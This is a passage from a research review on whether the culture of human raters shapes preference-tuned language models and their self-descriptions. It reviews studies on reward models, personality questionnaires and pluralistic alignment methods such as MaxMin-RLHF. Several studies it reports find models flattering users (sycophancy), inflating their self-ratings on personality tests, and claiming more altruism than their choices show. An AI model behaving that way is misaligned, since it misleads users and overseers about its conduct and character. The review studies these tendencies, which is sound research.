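This makes it more important to know how much of each gap depended on who happened to take part. Only 138 participants were Black, and they supplied about 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The effect appeared across seven models, but all seven were tuned on the same two sets of ratings, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the effect wasn't due to chance in recruitment. If a few unusual raters had skewed one set, they would have skewed every model tuned on it. Tuning two models on random halves of the White raters would have shown how much models can differ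 when their raters come from the same group.

Response style, meaning a rater's habit of giving high or low scores, may also have affected the results. Each participant saw five of 1,761 answers, drawn at random, so few would have scored two answers to the same prompt. The comparisons used for tuning presumably combined different people's scores. Response style would then add noise instead of cancelling out, and ratings from a group whose members varied more in this habit would be less useful for tuning.

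### How the ratings were used

Decisions unrelated to the raters' identities changed the models at least as much. Ali and colleagues reprocessed the same toxicity ratings in several ways and tuned a new set of models each time. They also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt against one another.

| What differed | Measure | Gap between the tuned models |
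|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White or Black raters' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |

The number of points on the rating scale mattered about as much as the raters' gender. Tuning on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, which was 22 per cent more than the 0.198 reduction from two-point ratings. The researchers made the two-point version by merging the original scores and dropping the neutral ones, so it also contained less data. People given only two options from the start might have rated differently.

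Keeping every rating lowered toxicity 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote, which Ali and colleagues interpret as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the advantage may come from having more data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers, so keeping only unanimous ratings discarded most of the answers and, unsurprisingly, worked worst.

A better comparison is between majority voting and averaging, because both reduce each answer's ratings to one. Averaging lowered toxicity by 0.229 and voting by only 0.158. Suppose three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 4 for toxicity. Voting gives a 1, which ignores the third person's objection, while averaging gives a 2. If the scores are 1, 2 and 4, there is no majority, and the researchers picked one of the scores at random. With about three raters per answer, this must have happened often, which may be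 why voting did little better than using a single rater's score, which lowered toxicity by 0.146.

Keeping disagreement made the model less toxic, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. This doesn't show that keeping disagreement makes a model more representative of the people who disagreed. But a company that wants to compare raters in two countries has to process both sets of ratings the same way, because differences in processing could easily have a larger effect than differences between the raters.

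### Native speakers and cultural questions

Guo and colleagues asked whether native speakers' preferences improve a model's answers about the speakers' own culture. Their dataset, CARE, contains 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and 31,700 answers. Native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The questions cover specific things such as foods or places, opinions about them, social norms, common sense, and language, including proverbs and slang.

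For each question, the researchers paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one and used DPO to tune four models on the pairs. They then tested the models on 150 new questions per culture, in that culture's language. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 by its closeness to a reference answer written by a person. These are the average scores before and after tuning:

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
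|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (Google) | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B (Meta) | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve scores rose, by about 0.4 points on average. Llama's Chinese score rose the most but remained well below Qwen's starting score. Mistral hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preference tuning can help. The AI judge's scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers, so its use is less of a concern here than in Ali's experiment.

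The models sometimes improved about as much without native speakers' preferences. Guo and colleagues also tuned them on a translation of UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection of general-purpose preferences in English. In Arabic, this raised Llama's score to 3.88, about the same as with CARE, and Gemma's to 5.77, compared with 5.85 with CARE. CARE had a clearer advantage in Chinese, where UltraFeedback raised Llama's score only to 4.16 and lowered Gemma's to 6.38. CARE's advantage may come from the subject matter as much as from the raters, because the two datasets differ in their questions as well as in who judged the answers.

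One experiment partly separates the effect of the raters' culture from the effect of what the questions are about. Guo and colleagues tuned Llama on equal numbers of pairs about the raters' own culture, about foreign cultures, or about both, all from the same collection of native speakers' ratings. On questions about the local culture, the mixture helped most and foreign pairs alone helped least. The subject of the questions therefore mattered even when the raters came from the same culture.

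CARE's raters also agreed far more than Ali's. When other native speakers re-rated a sample of the questions, agreement was 0.84 to 0.92. This allowed Guo and colleagues to rely on only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers to prepare the questions and give the main ratings. The high agreement also suggests that the ratings mostly reflect whether an answer is right. Some of the questions are hard even for locals. Japanese annotators immediately knew the answers to 93 per cent of the common-sense questions but only 17 per cent of those about specific things in Japanese culture.

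A model that learns the correct way to hand over a gift in Japan knows more about Japan, but it doesn't necessarily share a Japanese rater's taste in self-appraisals. The questions about opinions come closer to values, and Llama gained 1.7 points on these in Chinese. But the judge compared even opinions with a reference answer that one native speaker found acceptable, so the test can't show whether the model's views match the range found in China.

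### Neutral conversations from four countries

One experiment tuned models by country. It exists only as a forum post, which the forum's automatic filter rejected under a rule against text written with heavy help from a language model, so it deserves little weight. The experimenters used PRISM conversations in which participants could talk about anything, leaving out those about values or controversies. For each of the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, they took about 600 pairs of answers rated by participants from that country and used DPO to tune a copy of a very small Qwen model on them. They then asked the models survey questions on unrelated political and social topics and compared the models' answers with public opinion in each country.

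None of the four models was reliably closer in opinion to the country whose raters had tuned it. All four matched American and British opinion slightly better (about 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match) than Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). Their styles differed slightly. For example, the American version used more colons and the British version more question marks. A statistical classifier that used such features to tell these two versions apart was right 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing given how much its accuracy varied between tests.

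The result is unsurprising for a model with half a billion parameters tuned on a few hundred comparisons. A rater's choice between two replies about holiday plans may also be unrelated to her politics. Her taste in praise or modesty would presumably show up more easily in the tone of the model's answers, which the survey questions did not measure.

### Values set before preference tuning

Many companies train a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before tuning it on preferences. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured models' values throughout both steps to see when they change. They took 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, they had each model answer every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on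 the topic. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities over all the questions on that topic.

Training on example answers changed the models quickly, before raters compared or scored any answers. WildChat's examples come from real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Training on them raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. When people write the example answers, their culture may therefore matter more than that of the raters who come later.

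Bhatia and colleagues found that preference tuning on UltraFeedback rarely changed these values much, but their figures are less clear-cut. With DPO, the probability of a neutral answer fell by 10 to 13 points on abortion, immigration and climate change. With SimPO, another tuning method, support on climate change rose by 27 points, a larger increase than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

They attribute the generally small changes to the data. In standard datasets, the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same values, so a model learns little about values from the choice between them. When they built a synthetic dataset in which the two answers took clearly different positions, preference tuning did change the models' values, and the size of the change depended on the algorithm. This agrees with Zhang's finding that simulated raters could not teach a model their values when all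 the candidate answers were alike.

These results therefore suggest that raters have little influence over a model's values when the options they compare don't differ in values. They don't show that raters are unimportant. UltraFeedback also contains synthetic preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of replacing one country's raters with another's.

### What a reward model inherits

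A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model and may keep some of that model's leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the reward models came from the same developer and had learned from the same preference data, but the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

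A more systematic test used a psychological word list that distinguishes agency (pursuing one's own goals) from communion (forming and keeping relationships). The test included 27 positive versions of the question and 27 negative ones, such as asking for the worst thing ever. On the positive versions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative versions, which is consistent with the same leanings. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. Both kinds of model ranked communion words highly. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model, and five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based one.

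The leaning was already present in the language models. The reasoning behind DPO allows any two language models to define a reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. A word's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities in the two models. Very rare words can have enormous ratios, so Christian and colleagues gave more weight to words that the models might actually use:

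score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. If Gemma answered "Freedom" 10 per cent of the time and Llama 60 per cent, the score would be 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63. A word that is ten times as likely in Llama as in Gemma but very rare in both gets a score near zero. For the small versions of the two models, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 entries, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried.

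They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and they still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used small models, mostly one-word answers and general-purpose preferences. Preference data designed to teach agency or communion might work faster. They also cite Murthy and colleagues, who traced value trade-offs through training in 2026 and similarly found that the gaps between base models narrowed without closing.

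Agency and communion resemble the independent and interdependent selves of cultural psychology, though they are not the same. A company that recruits raters in Japan to get a more relationship-minded assistant might find that its choice of base model has a larger effect. CARE has about 1,500 training questions for Chinese and fewer for Arabic and Japanese, far below the 100,000 comparisons that Llama and Gemma needed to converge. Knowledge gained before preference tuning also mattered more in Guo's experiments with Japanese, where further training on Japanese text raised Llama's score from 2.63 to 5.69 and preference tuning then added only 0.32.

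### Separating the raters' influence from everything else

Differences between raters can still affect models that share an inherited leaning. If a company tunes two copies of the same model on ratings from two countries, both copies start with the same leaning, so any difference between them must come from the ratings or from chance in training. Christian's results explain why two companies' assistants might differ even with identical raters, but they don't show whether copies of one model would differ if tuned on different groups' ratings.

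The leaning could still hide the raters' influence. Suppose one country's ratings favour the proud version of a self-appraisal by a reward of 0.2, and another's favour the modest version by 0.2. With τ at 0.1, as calculated earlier, the two tuned models would write the proud version 88 and 12 per cent of the time. Suppose each reward model also inherits a leaning of 0.5 towards the proud version, and this adds to the reward from the ratings. The rewards for the proud version become 0.7 and 0.3, and the tuned models write it 99.9 and 95 per cent of the time. The ratings differ as much as before, but users in the two countries would hardly notice a difference between the models.

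The experiments that changed the raters can't show how often raters' culture changes a tuned model's values, because none of them isolated culture or measured how the raters saw themselves. In Ali's comparison, Germans and Americans rated the same answers, but in different languages, and no models were tuned on their ratings. In CARE, the raters, the language and most of the topics changed together, and nobody tuned a model on, say, Arab raters' judgements of Chinese questions to see what difference the raters made. The neutral conversations were all in English, but participants in each country chose their own subjects.

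The best evidence that changing the raters changes the model comes from comparing raters by gender, politics and ethnicity. Models tuned on these groups' ratings differed by three to five points on scales the researchers chose. The groups live in the same societies and often share a language and a school system. Raters from more distant cultures might disagree more, but the gaps between the tuned models would grow only if the candidate answers differed in ways those raters judged differently.

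## Whose ideal self do tuned models describe?

Tuned models provide less direct evidence about raters. Researchers can ask a model to describe itself or to choose the qualities it should have. If raters rewarded modest answers during tuning, the model may describe itself modestly, and its self-description may reflect the sort of person or assistant those raters admired. This evidence is easy to collect but hard to trace back to the raters, because many other things affect what a model writes about itself.

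### Better answers on a recognised test

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). Most people would like to score high on the first four and low on neuroticism. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models that companies have since replaced, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They varied how many items a model saw at once and started a new session for each batch, so the model could not see its earlier answers. These are GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

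| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The mean change here was 1.2 standard deviations, which would move a person from the average to above about 88 per cent of the population. The shift probably occurs because several items together look like a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time after seeing five items. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey changed its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. A tendency to agree with statements may explain part of the shift, because wording every item in reverse reduced the shift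 to 0.54 standard deviations.

Okada and colleagues measured how far newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, shift their answers when told to make a good impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the answers shifted significantly for all 45 combinations of model and trait. In a forced-choice format, where the models chose between two equally flattering statements, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. The forced-choice answers matched the invented characters' intended personalities somewhat less accurately than the ratings did, though there were also half as many of them.

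What counts as "desirable" here depends on whose standards researchers use. Okada and colleagues matched their statements using desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and warn that such ratings vary with culture and may reflect the majority's norms. In Heine's research, for example, European-Canadian and Japanese students put self-confidence at opposite ends of their rankings.

Recent models don't have every trait that Salecha's team counted as desirable. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. But it averaged 3.10 for extraversion, slightly below the human average of 3.18 and lower than GPT-3.5's 3.78. A careful, calm and only moderately outgoing character would suit an assistant in many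 countries.

### Thirty-two qualities in pairs

In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B about ideals directly. At a research sprint in August 2026, he adapted 32 qualities from five psychological questionnaires, including self-esteem, moral qualities and how clearly people understand themselves. He told each model that a future update would improve one of two qualities and asked which it should choose.

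Thirty-two qualities make 496 pairs. Yazan showed each pair to four models in both orders and under eight versions of the question, which gave 496 × 2 × 8 × 4, or 31,744, answers. Both orders were needed because models often choose an option because of its position. A quality's win rate is the share of its 31 pairings that it wins, with half a win if the model's choice changes when the options swap places.

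In the basic version of the question, honesty had the highest average win rate, at 84.3 per cent. Caring for the people the assistant works with followed at 80.2, and clarity about its own preferences at 79.8. Pride came last, at 9.7 per cent. These are the averages by group:

| Group of qualities | Number | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moral qualities | 7 | 62.2% |
| Clear self-concept | 7 | 61.2% |
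| Coherent identity | 4 | 60.8% |
| Connection with oneself | 2 | 60.7% |
| Self-direction | 4 | 42.0% |
| Self-esteem | 8 | 25.5% |

Every win for one quality is a loss for another, so the 32 win rates must average 50 per cent. The poor results for self-esteem push the average for the other 24 qualities up to about 58 per cent, and the top four groups are only slightly above that. Self-esteem's low position is therefore much clearer than the order of the top groups. Honesty's lead also varied between models. Its win rate for Qwen was only 50 per cent, but it rose to 77.4 per cent when improving one quality meant reducing the other.

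When Yazan swapped the two options, Claude changed its choice in 46 per cent of pairs and Qwen in 44 per cent. Such reversals pull a win rate towards 50 per cent, so they can't explain pride's low score. Claude gave pride 5.5 wins out of 31, a win rate of 17.7 per cent. Each reversal counts as half a win, so at most 11 pairs were reversals, and pride lost at least 20 pairs in both orders.

The comparisons asked which quality to improve, so a model that chooses other qualities over self-esteem doesn't necessarily have low self-esteem. Yazan suggests that someone who is already confident may prefer to work on something else. He also suggests that self-esteem may not seem relevant to an assistant's purpose, or that training may have taught models not to claim pride.

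When the question described an update for "an AI assistant" instead of "you", Claude's win rate for pride rose from 17.7 to 37.1 per cent, and Gemma's for satisfaction with what it is rose from 8.1 to 41.9 per cent. If self-esteem were irrelevant to the job, it should have won equally rarely in both versions. A habit of avoiding self-praise would explain the difference better, since it need not extend to praising others. But both rates stayed below 50 per cent, so irrelevance may still be part of the reason.

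*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models strongly favour themselves and describes this bias as deeply encoded. A model can therefore favour itself on one measure and rank pride last on another. Psychologists have found a similar conflict among East Asians, who describe themselves modestly but associate themselves with positive words about as readily as Westerners do.

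### An ideal self or a job description?

Yazan's ranking combines features of the independent and interdependent selves, which are usually contrasted. The models favoured clarity about their own preferences and a match between outward presentation and what they really are, both of which would fit an independent ideal. But resistance to other people's influence, independence from others' judgements and freedom from pressure to meet others' expectations all ranked in the bottom third, as one would expect of an interdependent ideal.

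The models' answers don't match those of particular countries any more closely. Their low ranking of self-esteem differs from the European-Canadian ideal of confidence. Heine's Japanese students also ranked self-confidence last, but they most wanted to be creative and decisive, and Yazan drew his qualities from questionnaires about self-esteem, morality and identity. The Pakistani students in Vaughan-Johnston's study wanted hardly more self-esteem than they had, so they might also have chosen other qualities over pride, but they were not asked to choose between pride and honesty. Yazan did not give his pairs to people, which would be the obvious way to find out whether any group answers like the models.

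The assistant's job explains more of the ranking. Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and honesty, care, helpfulness and fairness were all among the top six qualities. Similarly, a nurse in Toronto or Osaka who was choosing what a training course should improve would probably pick patience over pride, and her choice would reflect the demands of nursing more than the person she hopes to be.

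The ranking also hardly changed when Yazan asked which quality "the developers" should choose instead of which "you" should choose. Of 128 comparisons (32 qualities for each of four models), only three changed significantly. The models showed almost none of the conflict Higgins described between a person's own ideals and other people's ideals for that person, as one would expect if both versions of the question prompted the same description of a good assistant.

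The job description explains the wish for self-understanding less well, because an assistant can draft emails without clearly understanding what it is. Yazan suggests that models may have absorbed this wish from text about how poorly people understand AI. In that case, the wish came from writers who were not hired as raters.

### Answering as an American or a Korean

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that when prompts didn't specify a nationality, earlier models mostly expressed values like those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the GPT-4 models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 per cent of the countries and territories tested. *Which Humans?* also found that models performed cognitive tasks most like people in rich Western societies,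 and that the resemblance fell steeply with cultural distance from those societies.

A model can therefore describe many different selves, but how accurate are they? Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, had GPT-4 play an adult from the United States or South Korea 1,000 times each. The Americans answered a ten-item questionnaire in English and the Koreans answered it in Korean. Scores run from 2 to 14:

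| Trait | Real Americans | Simulated Americans | Real Koreans | Simulated Koreans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 8.88 | 10.04 | 8.47 | 9.60 |
| Agreeableness | 10.46 | 11.99 | 9.50 | 11.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 10.80 | 12.57 | 9.42 | 11.57 |
| Emotional stability | 9.66 | 10.10 | 8.36 | 9.56 |
| Openness | 10.76 | 11.43 | 8.46 | 10.71 |

GPT-4 got the direction of all five national differences right, but every simulated score was too high, by an average of 1.11 points for Americans and 1.70 for Koreans. As a result, the average gap between the countries shrank from 1.27 points to 0.69, and simulated Koreans scored higher than real Americans on three of the five traits.

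The paper's effect sizes can make a gap that shrank in the simulation look as if it grew. For conscientiousness, the gap fell from 1.38 points among real people to 1.00 in the simulation, but d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) rose from 0.56 to 1.10 because the simulated people varied much less.

Much of that remaining gap came from the language of the questionnaire. When the simulated Americans answered in Korean instead of English, their conscientiousness score fell by 0.86, from 12.57 to 11.71. Changing their nationality to Korean as well lowered it by only another 0.14, to 11.57.

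Niszczota and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have raised the scores for both nationalities, though they call their discussion speculative. If raters preferred a friendly and capable assistant, that manner may carry over into any character the model plays. They did not test a version of GPT-4 without preference tuning, so they could not check this.

Models may also exaggerate how highly people think of themselves. *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models' Representations* (Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn, 2026), a conference poster, reports that models reproduced people's tendency to self-enhance but overestimated its size. Better prompts and real data as a reference reduced the error. The published abstract gives no figures or breakdown by nationality. If the same exaggeration applied to everyone, it would misrepresent East Asians most, because they self-enhance least.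 The larger error for Koreans is consistent with this.

Simulated people can also differ for superficial reasons. Luo, Du and Qiu (2024), in *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write ten statements beginning "I am" as someone from each of 73 countries. Characters from more individualist countries mentioned relationships and group memberships less often, as psychologists would predict. The correlation was −0.37, so a country's individualism accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation between countries. But the Australian character ate Vegemite for breakfast and the Swiss character loved yodelling. GPT-4's training data evidently included descriptions of national differences, and the model may be repeating stereotypes when it reproduces those differences.

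### The same model in Chinese and English

Changing only the language of a prompt may also change the self that a model describes. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave psychological tests in English and Chinese to a GPT-4 model and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each test 100 times per language. In one test, the models chose between pairs of circles whose degree of overlap represented how close a person is to family or colleagues. According to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, both models chose more overlap in Chinese, which indicates a more interdependent self.

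The difference extended to advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a choice between two insurance slogans, one promising peace of mind for "you" and the other security for "your family". GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. Lu and his co-authors attribute such differences to the text on which the models were trained. That text could produce them even if the people who rated Chinese and English answers had the same preferences, although differences between raters could also have contributed.

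The effect may not hold in newer models. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, on 30 to 60 items per experiment and found little or no overall effect of language. When they repeated the circles task, only ERNIE's answers differed between languages. They argue that the original result reflected the particular models and questions used.

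Their replication has weaknesses too. Lu's team had not released its test items, so Sun and Wang wrote most of their own. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. But Lu's team had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this instruction could have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Their other experiments don't all share this flaw, and together the experiments make it unsafe to assume that a current model describes a more interdependent self in Chinese than in English.

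### What tuning contributes

If self-descriptions reflect what raters rewarded, they should change during tuning. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six small language models before and after their developers tuned them to follow instructions. The tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change reliably.

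The paper describes openness as about 1.5 standard deviations higher after tuning, but this is a misreading of its statistics. The researchers used the trait scores to predict whether a model was tuned. The coefficient of 1.48 means that with each additional standard deviation of openness, the odds that a model was tuned were about 4.4 times as high (exp(1.48)). It does not measure the difference in average openness between tuned and untuned models.

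Tuning also made the answers more consistent, which can itself change the average score. A model that answers at random will average near the middle of the scale. If it learns to give the same sensible answer each time, its scores can move towards the desirable end even if no rater rewarded a desirable personality.

Tuning involves more than raters' choices. The example answers that a model imitates may already present a cheerful, open-minded assistant. A written principle that the assistant should be honest could put honesty at the top of Yazan's ranking no matter who rated the answers. Guidelines telling raters to put truthfulness first would make raters from different cultures reward the same quality. Salecha and his colleague Johannes Eichstaedt told Dolan (2025), in *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias “exceeds typical human standards”*, that researchers still needed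 to find out which stages of training amplify the bias towards desirable answers.

None of these studies varied the raters' culture, so even if preference tuning produced the whole pattern, they couldn't show whether American, Filipino or Japanese raters would have produced a different one.

### Self-description and behaviour

A modest self-description matters less to users if the assistant still writes boastful emails. Han and colleagues tested whether the personality scores of 12 tuned models predicted their behaviour on five kinds of task. To measure sycophancy, for instance, they gave a model a moral dilemma, presented it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

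About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Instructing models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

Han and colleagues looked for these links within each model, which made them hard to detect. In effect, they tested whether a model was more sycophantic on the runs when it described itself as more agreeable. Tuned models describe themselves in much the same way every time, so there is little variation from which to predict behavior. A link could still exist between models, with those that describe themselves as more agreeable also being more sycophantic overall.

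*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' descriptions of their own altruism with their choices. The average self-rating was 77.5 per cent of the maximum, but the models made the altruistic choice only 65.6 per cent of the time. For Grok 4 Fast, the figures were 89 and 56 per cent. Questionnaire scores and percentages of choices are different measures, so the average gap of 12 points depends partly on how the researchers converted one into the other. People show a related bias, overrating themselves most on moral qualities such as honesty, according to *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*.

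### Before and after tuning by different raters

Researchers could make self-descriptions much more informative by tuning one copy of a model on ratings from Canada, for example, and another on ratings from Japan. Both copies would have the same original training text, written principles, candidate answers and instructions to raters, so none of these could explain a difference between them. The researchers would then test the original model and both copies on Yazan's pairs. Suppose pride won 40 per cent of its comparisons before tuning, 20 per cent after tuning on Canadian ratings and 10 per cent after tuning on Japanese ratings. Most of the fall would be common to both groups, and the raters' country would account for the ten-point gap between the copies. Tuning two more copies, each on ratings from a random half of the Canadian raters, would show whether chance alone could produce a gap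 that large.

The raters could answer the same pairs twice, once about themselves and once about an assistant. If the Japanese-tuned copy's ranking of qualities matched the Japanese raters' ranking for an assistant but not their ranking for themselves, the copy would have learned their idea of a good assistant rather than their ideal self. Both copies should also write the hospital administrator's self-appraisal, since a model that ranks pride last may still write the proud draft.

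## How can reward data be made to serve different populations?

If copies of a model tuned on Canadian and Japanese ratings did turn out differently, the company would have to decide what to do about it. It has at least five options:

| Option | How it works | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced pool | One reward model learns from equal numbers of choices from each group | Enough raters in every group |
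| A model for each country | Each country gets its own reward model | Ratings from each country, and knowledge of where the user comes from |
| Worst-served group first | Tuning raises the reward of whichever group currently does worst | Several choices from each rater, several reward models and costlier tuning |
| Individual adaptation | The reward changes with each user's past choices | Some choices from every user |
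| Public principles | Written rules drawn from a consultation guide the training | Participants, and someone to settle their conflicts |

### Balancing the pool

A company can balance its pool of raters by hiring equal numbers from each group or by counting each choice from a group with few raters several times. The second way is cheaper, but it adds no new opinions. The company also has to decide whether to treat countries equally or people equally. If France and India supply equal numbers of choices, each French person has about twenty times the influence of an Indian.

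In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how the balance between groups of raters affects a reward model's accuracy. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two. With equal numbers, it predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49 per cent, no better than guessing. At ten to one, it was 42 per cent. Most of the drop had already occurred at two to one, so even a moderately unbalanced pool can fail a minority.

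Balancing the rater pool still produces a single reward for everyone. As the example of the two groups and two drafts showed, when a narrow majority of a balanced pool prefers one draft, tuning can produce an assistant that nearly always writes that draft.

### Protecting the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The method requires no data on raters' nationalities. In a test with 60 simulated raters from two groups, it sorted every rater correctly after four rounds.

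During tuning, the algorithm works out the average reward that each group gets from the language model's current answers, and changes the model to raise the lowest one. When another group becomes the worst served, the algorithm switches to that group. It is looking for the model that maximises

lowest group's average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

Suppose group A makes up 90 per cent of users and rates the proud draft 1 and the modest draft 0.8, while group B rates the proud draft 0 and the modest draft 1. An assistant that always writes the proud draft gets an average rating of 0.9 across all users. If we ignore the penalty, the method would write the modest draft five times in six. Group A's average rating would fall from 1 to 0.83, and group B's would rise from 0 to 0.83. But if group A rated the modest draft 0, the method would write each draft half the time, and the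 average rating from group A, 90 per cent of users, would fall from 1 to 0.5 to raise group B's from 0 to 0.5.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared this method with ordinary tuning on three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 judged how often each tuned model's answers beat the starting model's by the standards of each group. These are averages over the three pairs:

| Training | First group | Second group |
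|---|---|---|
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Balancing the pool raised the second group's figure by 7.5 points, and the more elaborate method added another 4.3. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so the second gain is uncertain. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the ratings favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones, and Chakraborty and colleagues obtained reviews that were both. Those preferences are easier to satisfy together than the ones about a self-appraisal, which can't give the administrator most of the credit and also share it equally.

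Deciding which group is worst served is also difficult. Comparisons fix rewards only relative to one another, so engineers could add 1 to all of group B's rewards without changing any predicted choice, but group B might then no longer count as the worst served. Developers have to choose a common starting point, such as each group's average reward under the untuned model, and the result depends on their choice. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, also lists unstable training, the need for several reward models and the heavy computation of reinforcement learning among the method's practical drawbacks.

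### A reward model for each country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using PRISM ratings from each country. It left out Britain and the United States, treating their opinions as the majority's.

They began with a general reward model, one that other developers had already trained on broad preference data, and had it score both answers in every pair that a country's raters had judged. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability that the general model gives to the rater's actual choice. If the probability is above a cut-off, the researchers discard the pair, on the grounds that the general model has nothing to learn from it. They then give each remaining pair a weight:

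weight = min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

Here r is the general model's reward, and β controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows. Finally, they train a copy of the general model on the remaining pairs, multiplying each pair's influence by its weight.

The researchers' tuned settings were a cut-off of 0.7 and a β of 1.1. Four choices would fare as follows:

| r(chosen) − r(rejected) | General model's probability for the choice | Kept? | Weight |
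|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | No | |
| 0.5 | 62% | Yes | 1 |
| −0.5 | 38% | Yes | 0.63 |
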